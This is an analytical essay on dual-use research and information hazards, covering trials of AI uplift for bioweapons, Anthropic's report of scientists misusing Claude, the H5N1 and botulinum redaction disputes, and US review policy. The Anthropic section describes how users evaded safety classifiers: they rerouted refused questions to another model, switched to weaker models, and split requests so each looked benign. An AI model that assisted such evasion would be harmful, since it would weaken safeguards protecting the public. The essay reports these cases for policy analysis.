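More often, people have argued about uplift without measuring it. In 2005 *Analyzing a bioterror attack on the food supply*, by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, modeled what would happen if someone put a toxin into American milk. After the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the Academy not to publish it, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The journal delayed publication while the Academy's leaders met government officials, then published the paper that summer. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote in an editorial that the information a terrorist could use was already easy to find online, and that the analysis would help the government and the dairy industry protect the milk supply.

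Alberts compared the paper's inputs with the public record, but the government objected to their combination. Wein and Liu had worked out how the inputs interact, so the dairy industry could learn something from the paper, and an attacker might learn it too. The government published no evidence that a reader of the paper would do better than someone with a search engine. Based on both sides' public statements, Alberts had the stronger case, mainly because he could name the people who would use the paper for protection.

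*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) shows the same problem with software in place of equations. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to propose new drug molecules and avoid toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory invited them to a conference on the misuse of new technology, so they tested what would happen if they looked for toxicity instead. In less than six hours their software, which had learned from public data, generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

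They made none of the molecules and did not publish the new structures. Withholding the structures protected little by itself, because others could generate similar ones, and they wrote that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the structures, a data hazard, but published the idea of generating them, an idea hazard. They judged that their colleagues needed the warning because few people in drug discovery had thought about such misuse.

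The figure of 40,000 is a poor measure of uplift. The known agents were already in the literature, and the rest were predictions that nobody had tested. Someone who cannot make a known agent gains almost nothing from a long list of unproven ones. Capable chemists looking for a new agent would gain from the list, but there are far fewer of them.

### What the trials of AI assistance found

A language model compiles public information, and researchers can test what that adds by giving the model to one group and not to another. RAND published an early trial in 2024, in which fifteen teams planned a biological attack after being randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the judges' ratings showed no significant difference between the plans (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about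 64% of the time). The trial had too few teams to detect anything but a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now of historical interest only.

The largest gains have come in work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and exercises from eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may explain part of that advantage. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which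 suggests that people were not yet using the models as effectively as they could. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a large gain on questions meant to challenge specialists. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that most answers were still wrong. This is a fair objection to the headline ratio, but someone with several models can compare the models' answers and try again.

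Gupta and colleagues, a group from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants write whole attack plans. Those in the biology arm had taken at least one college biology course but had not completed a biology degree. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

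The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if scores rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. By this standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology. The lowest of the experts' average estimates of the chance that the AI-assisted biology plans would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. The method did find uplift for radiological weapons, which shows that it could detect an effect. Amazon retrained the model and tested it again before release. But the standard is demanding. A model that greatly helped beginners start a plan but did nothing for people who already had one would still be classed as giving no material uplift.

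*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which tested whether AI helps novices do the work rather than just plan it. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave a random 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

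| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The observed rates amount to four people succeeding with AI and five without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). On average, the respondents expected far more success in both groups and a clear benefit from AI. This is a reason to be wary of expert opinion on the subject, including the survey that Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. In that survey, 70% of more than a hundred national security specialists believed that AI already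 meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within three years.

So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that AI was useless. In the cell culture task, which requires keeping living cells healthy and free of contamination, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others. That gap was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main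 result, but it is the best available estimate of how mid-2025 models affected novices' success in the lab.

Tests of stronger models have mostly used people with more training. In a June 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI. The teams had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the model, though, so the time saved is the graders' guess, and the test included only six teams.

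When Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 with five biologists and a newer model, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The two exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of a user's lack of specialist knowledge when the user is already a trained scientist. In a separate trial in June, five teams of non-experts used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

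### Hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, offers one explanation for the poor laboratory results. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she compares the Soviet and American programmes with smaller efforts, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that money, materials and documents were rarely enough. The successful programmes had skilled people who worked together for years and managers who let them learn from one another. Kathleen Vogel makes a similar argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), drawing on interviews with scientists. She found that the laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in 2002 relied on skills that its published methods did not convey. In the 1960s, James Frank likewise criticised the popular belief that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper.

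If they are right, collecting papers adds little danger, because the papers leave out the hardest part. The reply is that a model, unlike a paper, can answer questions when an experiment goes wrong. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing live poliovirus, the virus Vogel studied. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on an international report on AI safety, argues that troubleshooting at this level means models now supply the kind of hands-on knowledge that once took years in a laboratory to gain.

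Both sides use "tacit knowledge" to mean two different things. One is unwritten knowledge, such as the usual reasons a procedure fails. An expert could explain it if asked, and a model can learn it. The other is manual skill and visual judgment, which a person acquires by practice. The troubleshooting test covers only the first kind, since its questions and answers are in writing.

The laboratory trial does not fully support either side. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much of the trouble came in a task that required selecting the right DNA fragments, where the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials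 and the novices could not tell. Those errors were failures of explicit knowledge, the area in which models have improved most since. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face and that no model can remove through explanation.

Some of the older reassurances no longer hold. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, earlier wrote that language models could not do science autonomously at an expert level. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the Fable 5 model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. RAND's null result concerned models that are now more than three years old. The 5.2% from the laboratory trial cannot be applied to today's models, and Reflection has only begun laboratory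 trials of more capable ones. The weaknesses that reviewers found in 2026 are more current, and include overconfident plans, invented figures and errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

Those weaknesses matter less to people who can spot them. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Most trials recruit novices, who are easier to find and seem the most obvious new threat, so these trials may be measuring uplift in the wrong group.

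### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) focuses on trained scientists. It describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

The first began in May 2026, when a safety classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers had built a way to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

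In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on newer models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical. In the third, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same understanding could help someone strengthen one.

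The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom toxins from many kinds of animals and built software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

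Anthropic called the people involved working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also said that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. Some of the coverage went beyond what Anthropic had claimed. Engadget ran the headline *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, although the article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) lists the five cases as examples of people "already trying to use AI to do harm".

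The disclosure shows that capable scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions, but it doesn't measure how much the models helped. The assessments are the company's own, and outsiders cannot check them. The first case shows why the comparison group matters. When Claude refused and the platform passed the question to another company's model, the user lost only the difference between the two models' help.

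Anthropic also found that skilled users can get help through requests that each look beneficial, so warning signs appear only when someone examines the requests together and in context. A developer therefore faces the problem of aggregate risk in its own users' messages. Even examining the messages together does not settle intent. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

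## Redacting a paper: the bird flu studies of 2011 and 2012

Reviewers may want to publish the warning in a result even when they think the result could help someone do harm. Redaction offers a way to do this by removing chosen details before publication. The best-documented attempt in biology involved two papers on bird flu, and the American government abandoned it four months after announcing it.

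H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it did not pass easily between people. Some experts thought it was unlikely ever to cause a pandemic.

Two research groups tested that belief with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent its paper to *Nature*. Both groups reported modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, and both identified genetic changes associated with this ability. A health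 agency that found the same changes in local poultry could use the results to act sooner, but someone might also learn from the results how to make such a virus.

### What the board asked for

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Scientists feared the government would respond by censoring research, and many pressed instead for self-regulation with the help of an advisory board. The government agreed and created the NSABB in 2004. Its members come from biology, medicine, law and security. NIH manages the board, which has no legal power over publication and can examine a project only when the Department of Health and Human Services asks. By January 2012 the board had received only six papers to review, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.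 Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the board only asked the authors to spell out the public health benefits.

In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge and board member, recounts that White House national security staff saw the bird flu manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Couriers delivered the papers to eight members on October 12, 2011. Over the next five and a half weeks, the full board exchanged hundreds of e-mails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board reached its decision on November 21.

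The government made the advice public on December 20. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people seeking to do harm. It also said that the authors should explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions more fully. The advice was not binding. The government promised people with a legitimate need a secure way to obtain the missing details.

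The board's members gave their reasons in an article of January 31, 2012, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They argued that if H5N1 kept its fatality rate and became able to spread between people, the result might be worse than the pandemic of 1918. The details of the research could help a person, an organisation or a government to develop such a virus. They thought the main benefit of the research was the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals at all, and governments could use that finding to prepare for a pandemic without a list of mutations. The members were unanimous, though the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall had at first disliked the idea of redacting anything. He changed his mind because the work looked too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that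 the journals could never take the details back once they had printed them.

Like Judge Warren in the hydrogen bomb case, the board's members gave no estimate of how likely the worst outcome was. They acknowledged that the risk depended on what adversaries wanted and could do, but Kathleen Vogel found in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014) that the intelligence analysts who assess biological threats did not see the manuscripts and became involved only after the board had given its first advice. The plan also left what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Readers of the redacted papers would still have learned that an airborne form of the virus was possible, which nobody had known before, and some experts might have needed little more than that to make it.

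### The reversal

The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17. The 22 people invited included the researchers behind the two papers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redacting them was "not viable" because health agencies urgently needed the results. They preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the work and a review of its safety. Scientific American reported that most of those present were academic flu researchers, so the consensus came largely from the field that restrictions would hurt most.

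Fouchier also corrected the impression that his virus was deadly and unstoppable, telling a scientific meeting that it did not yet spread like a pandemic or seasonal strain. Science noted that this differed from what he had reportedly said the previous September, and he did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Both authors then revised their manuscripts, and NIH asked the board to review them again.

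The board met on March 29 and 30. Members had two hours to read the new versions in silence, then questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing and some unpublished findings about the spread of the virus. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper, which involved less virulent strains, in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

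NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the eighteen experts disagreed about what Fouchier's virus did, although they all had the same manuscript and he was in the room. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly harmful and airborne. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the strain it came from, so they called the paper "immediately and directly enabling".

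The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help health agencies judge which wild strains were dangerous and choose strains for vaccines. They also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States keeping useful information to itself, and would become less willing to cooperate. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The dissenters seem to have been right that the benefit was not immediate, but this is a weaker objection to publishing than the risk of harm, since most research takes years to become useful.

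The two thirds of the board who voted to publish had not necessarily come to think the details harmless. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the members that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. They therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, without the middle course they had been able to choose in November. The acting chair, Paul Keim, said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was, and he and several others still thought controlled access would have been best. The microbiologist David Relman, who voted against publication, complained that he had too little time to assess new data that nobody had peer reviewed. Osterholm wrote to NIH that the presentations had been one-sided, which the official who ran the board denied.

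On April 19, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's later in the year, after the Dutch government required an export licence for it.

### Why the plan could not be carried out

By the time the board first saw the manuscripts, other people already knew a good deal about the work. Fouchier had described his results, though not in complete detail, in a lecture at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He had also consulted NIH staff, other scientists in his research network and the conference organisers about making the results public, and the manuscripts had gone to journal editors and reviewers. None of this was improper, because nobody had told him to keep the work secret. But redacting a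 paper removes details only from the published version. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought NIH should never have funded the experiments, told Butler and Ledford that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

The promise of secure access caused more trouble. The editors of both journals said they would decide about redaction once the government explained how genuine researchers could get the details. Keim said designing such a system was not the board's job. A group led by the security scholar John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier. Steinbruner said the group had told the board that the government would need a way to share such findings with vetted users, but that the warning had no effect.

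Deciding who needed the details was itself hard. Fouchier and colleagues listed 16 countries and territories that had recently had infections, along with international reference laboratories, makers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and other research groups. They warned that some of those groups might be close to creating a dangerous variant by accident and needed the details to avoid it. Their list of countries was sensible for tracking a bird disease, but it included Iran, and it is hard to imagine the American government agreeing to share the details with Iran.

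A long list of recipients also makes a leak likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 in 200 chance per year of letting the details out, through carelessness or theft. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 200, it is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real chances are unknown, but details that hundreds of laboratories on several continents need for their daily work will probably not stay secret for long.

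American law made the problem harder. Under a presidential directive of 1985, the results of fundamental research stay open unless the government classifies them. *Nature* and *Science* could therefore publish the papers or the government could classify them, but *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classifying them was impractical after researchers had done the work in the open. Export controls were a third option, but the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) explains that fundamental research is exempt from them only if scientists ordinarily publish it and the government does not review it for security before publication. If the government restricts a paper, the research may therefore lose its exemption. Researchers might then need a licence even to discuss the work with a foreign colleague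 in the same American laboratory, because the rules treat such a conversation as an export.

Foreign governments had their own objections. In May 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed on a framework for sharing flu samples in return for vaccines and other benefits. Health officials in Indonesia and elsewhere could fairly ask why they should keep sending viruses to laboratories whose results they were not allowed to read. If they had stopped, the redaction would have damaged the surveillance that the research was supposed to help.

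All these problems were harder because the review came after the work was finished. The experiments belonged to at least two of the seven types that a National Academies panel had singled out for close scrutiny in 2004. But when NIH convened experts in 2006 to choose priorities for flu research, they paid close attention to laboratory safety while concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to one of them, the virologist Robert Webster. The board itself had recommended in 2007 that institutions identify such projects early and plan how to communicate the results. Scientists resisted the extra work, and little came of the recommendation. An earlier review could have settled who would receive the details before the experiments were done. Instead, in late 2011, officials were trying to create a system for sharing the details confidentially while two journals, two governments and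 much of the press waited.

### How much the missing details mattered

Fouchier and colleagues argued that the redaction would protect nothing, because they had used only methods and information from the open literature and any good virologist could do something similar. Quist objected to classifying compilations on the same grounds. Their argument is right about the methods, which participants at the WHO meeting agreed were in wide use.

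It is less convincing about the results. Although each mutation in Fouchier's virus already occurred in some wild strain, the paper added the finding that this particular set was sufficient in ferrets. The American test for classification by compilation requires this kind of added association. Knowing the right set can also save a lot of searching. In an invented example, there are 230,300 ways to choose four items from fifty, and a paper that names the right four removes the need to consider the other combinations.

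The comparison exaggerates the work saved, because a competent laboratory would not need to try every set. Fouchier said before the March meeting that his group and Kawaoka's had found some of the same mutations, which surprised both men, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. While reviewing the papers, the board also learned that further work on the same question was nearing publication. If two groups using different approaches had reached overlapping answers at about the same time, others could probably do so too. The redaction would therefore have done little more than delay a first-rate flu laboratory.

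Redaction might have done more against people who could follow detailed instructions but could not do the original research. How many such people there are, and whether they could have succeeded even with the full paper, depends on how much of the work relied on unwritten skill, which nobody checked. Vogel, writing for the Belfer Center, criticizes the board for this. Its members talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or interview at length the staff who had done the experiments over several years. Casadevall knew the field, but his impression that the work was too easy to repeat therefore came from reading a manuscript. The Congressional Research Service thought that someone who had read the methods would still need further knowledge and skill to make the virus.

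The WHO participants said that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the redaction had removed, and also that health agencies urgently needed it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the details were so easy to work out, the agencies' own experts could have done so. Perhaps the participants meant that a leading laboratory could reconstruct the details but an ordinary public health laboratory could not. That is plausible, but attackers would differ in ability too, so redaction would have some value against the less capable ones.

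The March decision also shows how a review of one paper can miss aggregate risk. The majority approved Fouchier's manuscript because it did not show how to make a virus both airborne and highly harmful, and said that information enabling this should be left out. But according to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier had told the same meeting about another result that supplied what was missing. Osterholm expected it to appear in the next manuscript and wanted the board to review it. The members had to decide only on the manuscript in front of them, so if Osterholm had understood Fouchier correctly, they were approving one part of the information needed to make such a virus when Fouchier already had another part.

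### The botulinum papers

Two papers on botulinum toxin did appear in redacted form the following year. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick baby made a new type of the toxin, the first found in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. The existing antitoxins appeared not to work against the new type, so the team withheld its genetic sequence from both papers until somebody could develop a treatment (CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*). The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors deposit such sequences in a public database.

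Six scientists who had signed the board's article on bird flu welcomed the decision in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). They knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had details removed for security reasons, and they thought the journal had done what the board originally wanted for H5N1. They also listed questions the journal had left open, including who could see the sequence, who would preserve it, and when the secrecy would end.

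The case was easier than bird flu for three reasons. Only one laboratory held the bacteria, so nobody else could sequence a sample of their own. Doctors could act on the warning about a new toxin without seeing the sequence. The secrecy could also end once an antitoxin was available, because the danger would then shrink.

The people who were meant to develop that antitoxin still struggled to get what they needed. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011 and did not receive them until January 2014. In September 2012 an exasperated NIH official wrote to him about what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Hanover, also asked for the sequence. He said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel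 doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon, and said even part of it would have improved diagnostic tests worldwide. Without the sequence or the bacteria, other scientists could not check whether the toxin was new.

Even the source of the decision to withhold the sequence was unclear. The California department told the press that federal agencies had requested it, but later admitted that this was wrong. The agencies had supported publishing the discovery and asked for the bacteria, but had not recommended withholding the sequence. Scientific American reported at the time that David Hooper, an editor of the journal, had said the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan without the agencies' opinions. So the journal seems to have been reassured because it thought the agencies had endorsed more than they had.

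Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the papers. They knew from colleagues at the CDC that an existing antitoxin seemed to work after all. A June 2015 study confirmed this and concluded that the toxin was a variant of a known type (CIDRAP). Its lead author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the California team had tested an older and weaker antitoxin.

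The redaction therefore succeeded in keeping the sequence secret until the reason for secrecy had gone. But that reason was largely mistaken, and the secrecy helped to hide the mistake. The CDC could have discovered much earlier that its antitoxin worked if it had received the bacteria when it first asked. Arnon could have sent them without publishing the sequence, since American rules already covered transfers of dangerous organisms between laboratories, and the bacteria were eventually sent under those rules. Most of the harm came from the delay in sharing with legitimate researchers, which the redaction did not require.

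### When redaction can work

Redaction can work only if a well-read expert cannot supply the missing details from other sources. The authors are poorly placed to judge this because they already know the details, and WHO's participants had the same problem because they had read both versions. A fairer test would give the redacted manuscript to a few trusted experts who have not seen the original and ask how much of it they could reconstruct on paper. If they can reconstruct most of it in a week, the redaction withholds information from honest readers and does little to hinder an attacker. Otherwise, the journal has some evidence that redaction would slow an attacker down. The reviewers would have to keep their answers as secret as the original.

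The decision to redact also has to come before the conference talk and the wide circulation of drafts. Redaction is easiest when a single group holds the material, as with the botulinum bacteria. It is much harder when competitors are close to the same result, because another group may publish the details a few months after a journal withholds them. After the bird flu dispute, *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers in future, so an author who wants a redaction also has to find a journal that will agree to one.

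Somebody other than the author should hold the details. Arnon's fears may have been sincere, and a self-described friend at the Army's laboratory defended his right to make the judgment, but a scientist who controls the only copy also controls whether rivals can test the findings. Keim proposed in 2015 that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, and that laboratories could share it under confidential agreements, much as hospitals and banks protect sensitive records. This requires few enough recipients to keep the data secret. It suits a toxin for which a handful of laboratories could develop a treatment, but not bird flu, where surveillance depends on many laboratories in many countries.

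The parties should also agree in advance on what will end the secrecy. One reviewer of the botulinum papers suggested waiting a year or two and publishing everything once a treatment existed. It is hard to name an equivalent event for H5N1, since no vaccine would have removed the danger from every country where the virus circulates. Keim suggested a sunset clause, which would make the details public on a fixed date unless someone made a new case for withholding them. Such a clause prevents secrecy from continuing through neglect, but reaching the date would be a poor reason to release something still very dangerous.

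Most of this system does not exist yet. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends that governments, publishers and funders develop criteria for redacting or delaying details and promote secure platforms through which vetted researchers could obtain high-risk data. The NSABB asked in 2012 for a way to share such details. Even with a good platform, someone would still have to read later papers, because a detail that one journal withholds can become easy to infer from what three others publish.

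## Reviewing experiments before they produce the knowledge

The advisory board received the bird flu papers after the experiments were over. If a reviewer stops an experiment at the proposal stage, there are no findings to redact or leak, but the reviewer has to judge the experiment without knowing what it would find.

Reviewing experiments earlier does not by itself help with the risk from combining results. Two committees can each approve a sensible project without knowing that the results together would reveal something neither would have let a scientist look for. So the test for each American rule since 2004 is whether someone following it could have noticed that the results of separately approved projects could be dangerous together.

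### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

In 2004 a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone did them: those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to do the first review. Each entry on the list describes what a single experiment would do, so the list gives reviewers no reason to consider what other laboratories have found.

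The government turned a version of the list into a rule on March 29, 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the bird flu papers. Federal agencies had to search the projects they funded for any that involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven effects. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities a similar duty. The agencies also had to report the number of such projects to the White House. Counting them was a step towards the inventory anyone would need to spot two related projects, but a total doesn't show how two findings fit together.

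In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Of these measures, the pause dealt best with the risk from combining results, because no one has to work out which results would be dangerous together if the experiments are never done. However, it covered only three kinds of virus.

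The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review proposals that might create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Funders such as NIH decided which proposals to send to the panel. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Its members could hardly have noticed a pattern across the field from so few cases.

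A 2024 policy merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules, but Reason points out that funding agencies would still have decided which experiments received the tougher review. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that the American framework was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. Its reviewers, however, assessed each project separately.

### DEEP VZN

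The weakness mattered most for DEEP VZN, a programme that did not plan to enhance any virus. The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which then ran most American foreign aid, announced the five-year project in October 2021, with a budget of about $125 million and Washington State University in the lead. Its teams were to sample wild animals in up to a dozen countries, find thousands of unknown viruses, and work out which were most likely to cause a pandemic.

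Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the programme's best-known critic. He objected mainly to the last step. The genomes of the new viruses would be public, and much of the knowledge needed to misuse them already was. An attacker still lacked a good reason to believe that one particular virus would spread among people, and the programme set out to provide it. Sampling, sequencing and laboratory testing were each ordinary science, but the danger came from adding a credible ranking of the viruses to what was already in print.

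Supporters replied that these viruses already infect people who hunt, farm and trade near wildlife, so leaving them unstudied protects nobody from a natural outbreak. They said the programme would do no gain-of-function research and would train partner countries to detect outbreaks themselves. Knowing the most likely threats might also give vaccine developers a head start.

The training was worthwhile, but it did not require a ranking of viruses. The case for the ranking was weaker. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in *Nature* in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses could not predict the next pandemic, and that monitoring people for new infections was a better use of the money. If they were right, the ranking would have been of little use either to the vaccine developers the programme hoped to help or to the attackers Esvelt feared.

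USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023 after warnings from scientists and some officials, *The BMJ* reported that September. The dual-use rules had not required it to do so. Undiscovered viruses could not be among the 15 listed agents, and the 2017 framework excluded unmodified natural viruses. The critics saw the danger because they considered the whole programme alongside the public record. USAID could act on their warning because it funded every stage, whereas if five agencies had each funded one stage, none could have ended the whole programme alone.

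### The policy of July 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order directed agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear which of the older rules applied in the meantime. The new policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

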